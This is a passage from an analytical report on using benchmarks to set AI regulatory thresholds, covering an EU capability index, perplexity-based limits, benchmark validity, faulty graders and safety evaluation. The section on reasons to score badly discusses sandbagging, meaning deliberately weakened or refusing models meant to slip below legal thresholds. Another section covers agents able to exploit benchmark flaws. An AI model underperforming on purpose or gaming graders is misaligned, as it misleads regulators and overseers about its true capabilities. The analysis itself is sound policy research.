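where mᵢ is the average score on the test, sᵢ is the spread and cᵢ is the weight that the analysis gives it. With the study's data, this becomes

index = 2.60x₁ + 3.27x₂ + 2.30x₃ + 1.98x₄ − 5.25.

Here x₁ to x₄ are the scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as fractions, so 73.5% is 0.735. An average model gets an index of about 0, and one with perfect scores gets 4.90. The four weights cᵢ are almost equal. GPQA has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were less spread out, so the multiplier doesn't show that GPQA is the most informative test.

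The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the standardised scores, and the second for another 18%. So a single index captures most of the differences between these models on these tests. But a model could be unusually strong in one area, such as programming, and still have an unremarkable index.

The regulator then picks a reference model, and its index becomes the threshold. The study uses GPT-4o as an illustration. Its index is

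2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98,

or 0.99 with unrounded multipliers.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
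| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reach this threshold. Only two would if the regulator had chosen o1-preview as the reference. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025, and they leave the choice to the regulator's legal and political judgment. Statistical methods cannot determine which reference to use, and the choice affects far more models than any refinement of the weights.

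### What went wrong with DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest openly available reasoning models of early 2025, yet the formula puts it 31st of 33:

2.60 × 0.499 + 3.27 × 0.071 + 2.30 × 0.265 + 1.98 × 0.226 − 5.25 = −2.66.

R1's score is below that of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, scored 1.83. According to the study, R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, so the harness marked those questions wrong. The study calls the elicitation "broken" and warns that the table may contain other cases like this.

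R1's 7.1% on GPQA probably reflects a fault in the test, because a model that guessed at random would get about 25% on its four-option questions. The same is probably true of QwQ-32B-Preview's 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would get about 10%, since that model solved 80.5% of the programming tasks. The table also gives Llama 2 7B an oddly high 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing scores by statistical estimation, and this may be one of them.

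A regulator could easily reject scores below the guessing rate, but a milder failure would be harder to notice. If a model ran out of tokens on one question in five, a true score of 70% might become 56%, which looks plausible. Faulty scores also affect every other model's index, because the averages, spreads and weights all come from the same table. The demonstration shows that the index is easy to calculate, but officials would need much cleaner data before using it to impose duties.

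### How precise the line is

The study tests whether the index is robust by altering the data and measuring how closely the new ranking agrees with the original. It uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair of models stays in the same order and 0 when as many pairs are reversed as preserved.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points in every score | 0.97 |
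| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Removing one of the four tests | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Removing two tests | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Removing 20 of the 33 models before fitting | 0.98 |
| Removing 30 of the 33 models | 0.81 |

The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means about 23 pairs reversed order. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary.

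That conclusion is reasonable for ranking models that range from Llama 2 to o3-mini. It is much less convincing for a legal threshold, where all that matters is whether models near the line end up on the correct side. A model near the line can cross it even if the ranking stays 97% intact.

Mistral Large's index of 0.94 is only 0.05 below GPT-4o's. Each correct GPQA answer adds 3.27/198, or about 0.017, to the index, so three or four more would have taken Mistral Large to the threshold. The usual standard error for a 44% score on 198 questions is about 3.5 percentage points. That moves the index by about 0.12, so the sampling error on this test alone is more than twice the gap. Even the smallest noise in the robustness tests, 2.5 points in every score, moves the index by about 0.13 and would by itself put Mistral Large over the threshold about one time in three.

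Some of this error cancels out because both models answered the same questions. The remaining error depends on how many questions one model got right and the other got wrong. Their percentages correspond to 87 correct answers for GPT-4o and 83 for Mistral Large. If their results differed on 60 questions, the standard error of the difference in their indices from GPQA alone would be about 0.13. The standard error would be smallest, about 0.03, if GPT-4o solved everything Mistral Large did and four more. Even then, the gap of 0.05 is less than two standard errors. The study doesn't publish the result for each question, so outsiders can't tell which case is nearer the truth.

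More testing would help with only part of the problem. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging three runs for GPQA, which reduces random variation in a model's answers but not the error from the choice of its 198 questions. A legislature could remove that second error by defining the threshold as a score on those exact questions. But the Act's criterion is a model's capabilities, and a developer could fairly object that four answers about chemistry and physics don't separate an advanced model from an ordinary one.

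The agent tests could have more sampling error, because the study suggests using a subset of only 50 software repairs to limit the cost. With that few tasks, the score of a model that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

A regulator could deal with most of this by treating the threshold as a band. A margin of 0.25 on either side, about two standard errors, would contain only GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini. Officials could test the last three further and, if the underlying scores were sound, rely on the formula for the other 29 models. The Act suits this approach because the Commission can designate a model under Annex XIII even if it falls below a numerical threshold.

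### Reasons to score badly

If scoring above a threshold triggers legal duties, developers have a reason to want low scores, even though customers and investors reward high ones. Developers that want to contest the computation presumption already have this incentive, because low scores are their best evidence.

Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a developer can get a low score. It can make the model worse, either in general or on one test, or it can test a capable model badly. Lowering performance on a single test would harm the model less than making it worse in general. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an index of 1.34, and losing 11 points on GPQA would have put it below the threshold with its other scores unchanged.

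The study's cost-saving procedure makes this easier. To avoid running every test on every model, it proposes three steps:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% doesn't have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining tests and calculate the index.

The cut-offs are illustrative, but they would considerably reduce testing in the study's own data. Nineteen of the 33 models would need only one test, and none of them has an index above GPT-4o's. But a developer could avoid the remaining tests by failing only the first. If o3-mini had scored 14.3 points lower on MMLU-Pro, at 64.9%, its testing would have ended at step one, even though its index would still have been 2.74, nearly three times the threshold. Testing of DeepSeek-R1 would also have ended at step one, without anyone intending it.

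The study proposes several countermeasures. The rules would specify the test procedure in detail, including the prompt style, sampling settings and number of runs, which leaves less room for poor elicitation on question-and-answer tests. They would also forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and regulators would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch those who do. If the regulator gets a substantially higher score using the method the developer said it used, the regulator's score would count. The regulator might also keep some questions hidden.

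Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because a low score makes a product look weak. This works best if the official score is public. A developer that files its score confidentially can advertise a higher one from different settings, and the difference wouldn't prove dishonesty, since scaffolds and repeated attempts could legitimately account for it. Reputation also discourages cheating more on tests of general ability than on tests of dangerous capabilities. Customers would notice if a model couldn't program, but few would complain about a low score on a test of weapons knowledge.

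The regulator's right to rerun the tests therefore seems the strongest of these measures. Stan reports that the Commission's powers since August 2026 include evaluating models before release. But rerunning a test reveals poor elicitation only if the officials are at least as skilled as the developer. Officials also can't tell from a rerun whether the developer deliberately weakened a model or the model is simply weak.

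### When the tests run out

A threshold also needs tests that can still distinguish between models scoring near it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* models a question's usefulness as a simple curve that peaks when the question's difficulty is close to the ability of the best models. Its usefulness declines as those models improve, because they all answer it correctly. Replacement questions then have to be harder, and the experts who can write them are scarcer and more expensive.

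This affects some thresholds more than others. If the law had fixed the threshold permanently at GPT-4o's level, an easy test could still show that a new model was above it. But the Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so the threshold has to stay near the top, where saturation starts. The index also flattens there. Halving a model's error rate on every test from 40% to 20% raises its index score by 2.03, but halving it from 4% to 2% raises the score by only 0.20.

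Hobbhahn and colleagues count a test as saturated when the three most capable models are all within one percentage point of its ceiling. This rule is hard to satisfy. On GPQA, which has 198 questions, each of the three models could miss at most one. If the answer key were wrong on ten questions, a perfect model would get about 95%, and the test would never count as saturated. The rule lets the regulator lower the ceiling to account for such errors, but someone has to find the faulty questions first. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval was plausibly saturated by May 2025, although the best three scores in their table were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, well short of what the rule requires.

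By late 2026 the proposed basket is out of date. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February because of leaked answers and faulty tests. The study had already described MMLU-Pro as possibly close to saturation, and o3-mini had reached 95.2% on MATH-level-5. GPQA was clearly unsaturated in early 2025, but GPT-6 Astra can now solve research problems in theoretical physics, so graduate-level questions with four options probably do little to help officials compare it with its closest rivals. Outside this basket, the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR.

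The study proposes updating the tests, the thresholds and the instructions every six months, with help from an expert group. The Commission would have had to do this at least twice by now. Each update would require new calculations, because an index of 0.99 means nothing once the basket of tests changes. Officials would have to run the reference model on the new tests, which they could do only if its developer still made it available.

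Raising the threshold can remove older models from the class even though they haven't changed. This fits the European Commission's explanation that systemic risk comes from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. It also lets the AI Office concentrate on a small number of developers. But a model that could help someone attack a power grid can still do so after a better model appears.

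### A second trigger

Vanschoren, who co-wrote the index, addresses this gap in a companion study. He proposes a "dual-trigger" system, in which a model's classification would depend on both its general capabilities and any harmful tendencies that safety benchmarks reveal. A model less capable than the leading ones could then be classified as a systemic-risk model if, for example, it readily helps with cyberattacks.

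The proposal has two tiers of testing. Every model would take the basket of capability tests and some inexpensive tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scores below the capability threshold and shows no warning signs on the other tests would normally need no more testing. All other models, and any model meant for a high-risk use such as medical diagnosis, however weak, would also take targeted safety tests on subjects such as weapons and hacking.

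This saves money, but it partly defeats the purpose of the second trigger, which is to catch weaker models that would still help with a nuclear attack or a cyberattack. A general chatbot of that kind would leave after the first tier, which tests for neither. Adding a short weapons and hacking test to that tier would fix this at some cost.

Vanschoren also doesn't make clear whether a model would have to meet both triggers or just one. He writes of a "combination", but also wants safety tests to catch dangerous models regardless of their general ability, which makes sense only if one trigger is enough. Requiring both would be a serious mistake, because a very capable model could avoid the strictest duties by refusing the test's requests, and its developer could train it to refuse them. Article 51 already rules out requiring both, since high-impact capabilities are sufficient by themselves.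 A safety trigger could only add models, presumably through the Commission's power to designate them. Even then, the Commission might have to update Annex XIII first, because the Annex mentions evaluations of "capabilities" and a refusal rate doesn't obviously measure one.

Safety benchmarks aren't ready to serve as legal thresholds. Vanschoren describes them as immature and incomplete, and says those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One survey he cites lists 144 safety evaluations. Many are narrow, and many use model-written questions, which can be unreliable. On AILuminate, a broader benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard and keeps some prompts private, many models fail more than 10% of the time. A 10% threshold would therefore cover many models, but nobody has shown that a model with a 12% failure rate poses a systemic risk while one with 8% doesn't.

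### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure that doesn't depend on a list of questions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

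loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens),

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter every time, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. It is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A lower number is better.

OpenAI takes this measurement after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. There is some reason to think the result reflects general ability. Du (2024) found that pretraining loss predicted performance on 12 sets of tasks regardless of the size of the model or its training data. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. If dangerous abilities also appeared at a predictable loss, a limit set just above it would be very useful, but nobody has shown that they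 do.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that ignored it. For now it is a suggestion for a voluntary agreement, with much less force than the EU's rules.

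OpenAI did publish loss figures for 13 of its models, measured on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), another METR report, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

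The change in pace matters for anyone setting limits. If developers agreed on a limit 0.05 below the loss of today's best model, the new rate would give them about four months to prepare safeguards before reaching it, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

The new rate may not last. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress within a few months. In gw's view, the steep line reflects a company catching up, and METR should have discussed that explanation. The objection is plausible and affects how far ahead one can forecast, but it doesn't affect whether a particular model has crossed a limit.

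Two broader capability indices didn't show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's later hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, which a measure of next-token prediction wouldn't capture. If the hypothesis is right, the loss and a model's practical ability can change at quite different rates.

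The most detailed reply came from a competitor, Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, one of which involves reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of this stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. A limit on loss alone would treat the two models the same.

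A limit on pretraining would also change what developers do. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees two problems with such a limit. Developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods, so ability might jump once the limit loosened. Like the EU index, the limit would give developers near it a reason to make their models look worse. A developer could, for instance, leave most code out of pretraining, get a poor loss on a test made of code, and teach the model to program afterwards.

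Pachocki's proposal can accommodate some of this criticism because, as Kaplan describes it, developers would base their common limits on loss "and other measurements", not loss alone. It also has an advantage over the EU's present threshold, which counts training operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is much better than computation alone, because a large part of recent progress seems to come from using computation more efficiently. A model that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the operations could fall below a computation threshold but would still meet a loss threshold. However, the EU's count includes later training stages, which pretraining loss does not measure.

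A regulator that wanted to use loss would first need a common test. Rivals can't measure their models on OpenAI's private code, and results on different texts aren't comparable, because some text is easier to predict. Models also divide text into tokens differently. If one model has a loss of 0.80 per token and its tokens average four characters, while another has a loss of 0.66 and its tokens average three, the second has a lower loss per token but a higher loss per character (0.22 against 0.20). Officials would therefore have to measure loss per character, on text that no developer had seen, and get access to each model as it was before reinforcement learning, a version that companies often don't release. Article 51 might allow this, since it lets the Commission add "indicators" as well as benchmarks, but the Commission would still need a separate test for what the model learned from reinforcement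 learning onward.

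## Whether benchmarks measure the abilities they name

Pretraining loss directly measures how well a model predicts text. Most benchmarks are named after broader abilities, such as "reasoning" or "software engineering". Even when a score is accurate and the developer has disclosed every setting, a reader still has to decide whether the test measures the ability it is named after. This is the question of construct validity.

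### Right answers for the wrong reason

In 2023 the researchers Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, the model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy ones added later. GPT-4 had probably memorised the older problems. Its score on them was accurate, but it mostly measured recall, whereas a person normally has to reason out a method to solve such problems.

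A model can also take a shortcut on material it has never seen. One image classifier identified collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy by detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A hospital would mainly want such a model for undiagnosed patients, who don't have drains.

Exams written for people may also fail to measure the same abilities in language models. Someone who passes a bar exam can usually also read a contract and notice when a client has left something out, because law students tend to learn these skills together. A language model that passes may lack the other skills. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, and argue that such exams overemphasise what language models are good at.

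### Evidence that a test deserves its name

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. *Measurement Without Validity* applies psychology's standards of evidence to AI agents.

A benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover the whole ability, not just the part that is easiest to score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers. The benchmarks for a whole field can also have poor coverage. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes a study by Blagec and others, who compared existing medical benchmarks with the tasks that clinicians wanted AI to do. Most of the benchmarks didn't match those needs,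 and none covered the tasks that clinicians wanted most urgently.

Scores should also agree with other measures of the same ability, and agree less with measures of different abilities. Suppose a reasoning test ranks models exactly as a trivia quiz does. It might still measure reasoning, if the models that reason best also know the most, but the scores alone can't show that it does.

The most useful evidence for a buyer shows whether the score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as whether a software project accepts a model's code. This is called criterion validity, and it takes the most work to establish because someone has to observe the outcome.

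### What two reviews found

Bean and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in published benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a language model to cut these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that met the criteria, and answered a standard set of questions about each paper.

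About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. The evidence of construct validity could be as little as an argument that the design captured what users want.

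These figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and many of the 445 probably never appear in a system card. The review is good evidence about how researchers build benchmarks, but weaker evidence about the few dozen scores developers usually publish.

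*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024. It starts with well-known critiques of benchmarks, follows the citations, and sorts the complaints into nine groups, one of which is weak construct validity. Because it collects only critiques, the review shows what can go wrong but not how often. It does help explain the contested definitions that Bean and colleagues found. People disagree about what counts as "fair" or "offensive", so a benchmark for either has to adopt somebody's view, and a single score does not show whose.

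### Graders that fail good work and pass bad work

Agent benchmarks use more realistic tasks, which should better represent the abilities the benchmarks name. But there are often several good ways to complete a realistic task, and a simple automatic check may accept only one.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. They concluded that 23 of the 150 (15.3%) were not the agent's fault. In 16 cases the agent had done the task and the grader rejected the result, and in the other seven the task was impossible. One impossible task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. They found wrong verdicts in 5 of the 23 failures from WebArena but in none of the 24 from WorkArena, which checks records in a business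 database.

Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit can't show how often bad work passes. Other studies suggest it is common. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites an audit of 30 leading agents on SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes. About one in five of their "solved" repairs was wrong but passed weak tests. In SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found some tests that rejected working code over details missing from the task description, and others that checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass.

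*Measurement Without Validity* cites a study in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks, presumably because the right outcome in the tasks it passed was to leave the bookings alone. If a working agent scores 60% on such a test and passes all the tasks that require no action, it has completed only about 35% of the rest.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for such faults. The model flagged serious faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%), where most answers are numbers, and above 40% in medicine and safety.

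The auditing model also makes mistakes. The team tested an earlier version, Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark whose maintainers had independently repaired some tasks. Only 58% of the model's findings closely matched a fault the maintainers had fixed, although some of the others were probably real faults the maintainers had missed. The model also missed a third of the faults they had fixed. Because false findings raise the total and missed faults lower it, the estimate of a quarter may be roughly right for the whole collection even if many individual findings are wrong.

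A task can also be open to cheating even if no agent has cheated on it yet. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) identified 24 tasks in a benchmark called AutoLab where an agent could earn credit without the intended ability, mostly because of leftover files or weaknesses in the grading software. Several agents did the work properly anyway, so their scores were fair, but the next model might exploit these flaws.

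### Simulated customers

The language model that simulates the customer in customer-service benchmarks can also distort the score. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced that model with 451 people on τ-bench, which covers shops and airlines. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%. The simulators tended to give all their details at once and stay polite. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people.

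The people also judged whether the agent had done what they wanted. They rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations the automatic grader had failed, and rated as unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of those it had passed. Given the official success rate of 63.6%, these figures imply that the people would have passed about 68% of all conversations, but disagreed with the grader on nearly half. So the score was about right as a total but was a poor guide to which people the agent had helped.

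A satisfied customer doesn't always mean that the agent acted correctly. Someone may be delighted to get a refund that the shop's policy forbids, and the grader would be right to fail the agent for giving it. But a shop that wants satisfied customers would need to know both whether the agent passed and whether the customer was satisfied.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, spread evenly across six difficulty levels, on which the agent succeeded an average of 50% of the time with a simulated customer. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, but only 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated score therefore overstated the agent's success with the Black American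 group by about ten points, though it was accurate for the white American group.

The researchers also found that simulation underestimated the agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Chance explains at least some of this. A task counted as "hardest" if the agent had failed it in all five simulated runs. A few of those failures were probably bad luck, so the agent should do better with any new set of customers. The gap between dialects is more convincing, because it remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, and all participants drew from the same 18 tasks.

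*Measurement Without Validity* argues that faults in tasks, simulated users and graders compound. If the three stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, only 42% remains. The paper calls this calculation a heuristic, and it should be treated only as one, because errors can also cancel. A polite simulated user raises the score and an overly strict grader lowers it, so the total can be right by accident. The same benchmark could still misjudge the next model, which may gain more from the polite user or lose more to the strict grader.

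### Scores beside real work

One direct way to check a programming score is to have the software's maintainers review the same code. METR (2026) did this with 296 AI-written changes to three software projects, all from tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Four of the projects' maintainers decided whether they would accept each change, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

Maintainers sometimes reject even good code. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted years earlier. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the automatic tests. Some had poor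 style, and others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

METR is careful not to conclude that the models couldn't do better. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after a reviewer objects. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. A more recent benchmark, *sudo L7* (2026), tests for some of the maintainers' concerns. More than half of its pass-or-fail criteria cover something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent warned about a risk. The strongest agents pass about half of their attempts.

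Acceptable code is still not the same as time saved. In early 2025, when the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it. It then repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, assigning each task at random to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) gives these results:

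| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Programmers who returned for the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Programmers new to the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include the possibility of no change, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates.

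Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but not obviously better. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups studied, METR's staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew from the first trial how wrong such impressions can be.

The benchmark score can still be correct, because it and the trials measure different things. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model working alone can make certain tests pass, while the trials measure how long people take to do work of their own choosing with a model's help. A developer who cites the score as evidence of productivity has to show that the two are related, and the evidence for that is still weak, even in programming, where researchers have studied it closely.

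### Why rankings still agree

Defenders of benchmarks can fairly reply that models that do well on one test usually do well on others. In the data behind the index proposed for the EU, a single component accounted for 69% of the variation in scores on four tests, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of tests. If the scores followed a bell curve, two of the tests would rank a random pair of models the same way about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated tests. Combining several tests should rank models more reliably than any one test.

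In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) makes a similar case for using many tests. Each may have wrong answers or odd wording, but a capability estimate based on all of them can be more reliable than any single score. This works if the tests have different faults. If every mathematics benchmark uses short problems with one numerical answer, averaging scores from a hundred of them won't show how a model handles a long problem with missing information.

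The agreement may also reflect the models' size. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Kearns found something similar in results from a public leaderboard of language models. The usual statistical method for finding the abilities behind test scores produced one dominant factor, which seemed mostly to reflect model size. His alternative lets size influence several abilities, which in turn influence scores, and allows for measurement error. It removed the dominant factor and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method that ignores measurement error. The scores therefore seem to reflect more than size, but predicting results on another benchmark doesn't show that the method can predict results at work.

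Model size also helps to explain why agreement between benchmarks can be strong over a wide range of models and weak among the best. Similarly, children's foot size predicts their reading ability across a whole school but hardly at all within one class. A buyer can use almost any respectable set of benchmarks to rule out a model that is years behind, and a regulator can use one to pick out the most capable models for closer study. Choosing between the top two for a particular job is much harder. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of 100 programming tasks graded roughly as a project's maintainer would grade them, the two best models were statistically tied but had complementary strengths. A company whose work resembled the tasks that only one of them handled well would be wrong to treat them as equals.

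### Matching the disclosure to the claim

How much a developer should have to disclose depends on what it claims. Claiming "The model is an expert programmer" requires much more support than claiming "The model passed 80% of these 500 tasks", which requires little beyond the test settings and a sound grader. The table draws partly on Bean and colleagues' checklist for people who build benchmarks.

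| Claim | What to disclose besides the score and test settings |
|---|---|
| The model can do tasks like these | How the test's authors chose the tasks; how often the grader passes bad work and fails good work; the score for guessing or doing nothing |
| The model has the ability in the test's title | A definition of the ability and what the test leaves out; results on other tests of the same ability and on tests of different ones; results after rewording that shouldn't matter; the kinds of mistake the model makes |
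| The model will be useful for a particular job | Expert verdicts on its actual output; results with real users, including who they were and what they were doing; how closely earlier models' scores predicted their results in that job |

Some researchers already publish information about their graders' accuracy. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on agents that use websites, tested two automatic graders on 549 cases and reports that they were 98.9% and 98.2% accurate. A human audit then found eight tasks with faulty checks or unnecessary requirements, which the researchers corrected. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which builds programming tests automatically, had engineers review 58 of its grader's verdicts. They rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed an attempt at a task whose description left out necessary details. With this information, readers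 can allow for a grader that is sometimes too harsh, which they couldn't do from the score alone.

The evidence in the last row of the table is expensive to gather, and a small developer may have no real users to study before release, but it can make a narrower claim instead. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of school maths, although they think contamination has probably raised scores over time and note that its creators didn't analyse the models' errors. They also want more clarity when people use it as a test of logical reasoning. A developer that reports its GSM8K score under the heading "school maths" should still check for contamination, but it needs no further evidence about reasoning.

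## What benchmark results show about safety

The claim that a model is safe needs more support than any other claim a developer might base on benchmark scores. Developers can argue for it in two ways. A low score on a capability benchmark may show that the model can't do serious harm, and a good score on a safety benchmark may show that it won't. Evidence for one of these conclusions is often irrelevant to the other.

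### Unable or unwilling

To argue that a model is unable to do harm, a developer has to meet three conditions. The test must include the dangerous task, or a step in it that an attacker couldn't skip or do another way. The testers must try at least as hard to draw out the ability as a determined attacker would. The result must also hold after people give the model better tools or train it further. This last condition is hardest to meet for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and alter it.

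Arguing that a model will refuse harmful requests takes more evidence than arguing that it is incapable of fulfilling them. The test requests must resemble what users and attackers will send, the model must behave in use as it does in tests, and any remaining failures must be rare enough for the number of people using it. The safeguards must also stay in place. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, describes a pilot benchmark in which open-weight models altered to stop them refusing had almost no guardrails. A good safety score for the original model is therefore not evidence that altered copies are safe.

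In both arguments, evidence of danger is stronger than evidence of safety. If a model breaks into a test network once, without having seen the solution, it can break into networks like that one. If it fails ten times, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used a poor scaffold or allowed too few attempts. Similarly, one harmful answer proves that the model sometimes gives harmful answers, while a thousand harmless ones only suggest that it rarely does.

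A model can also score poorly on a capability test because its safeguards worked. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions when it tested Claude Fable 5. Vals AI published one set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Reading a low biology score in that set as ignorance of biology would be a serious mistake.

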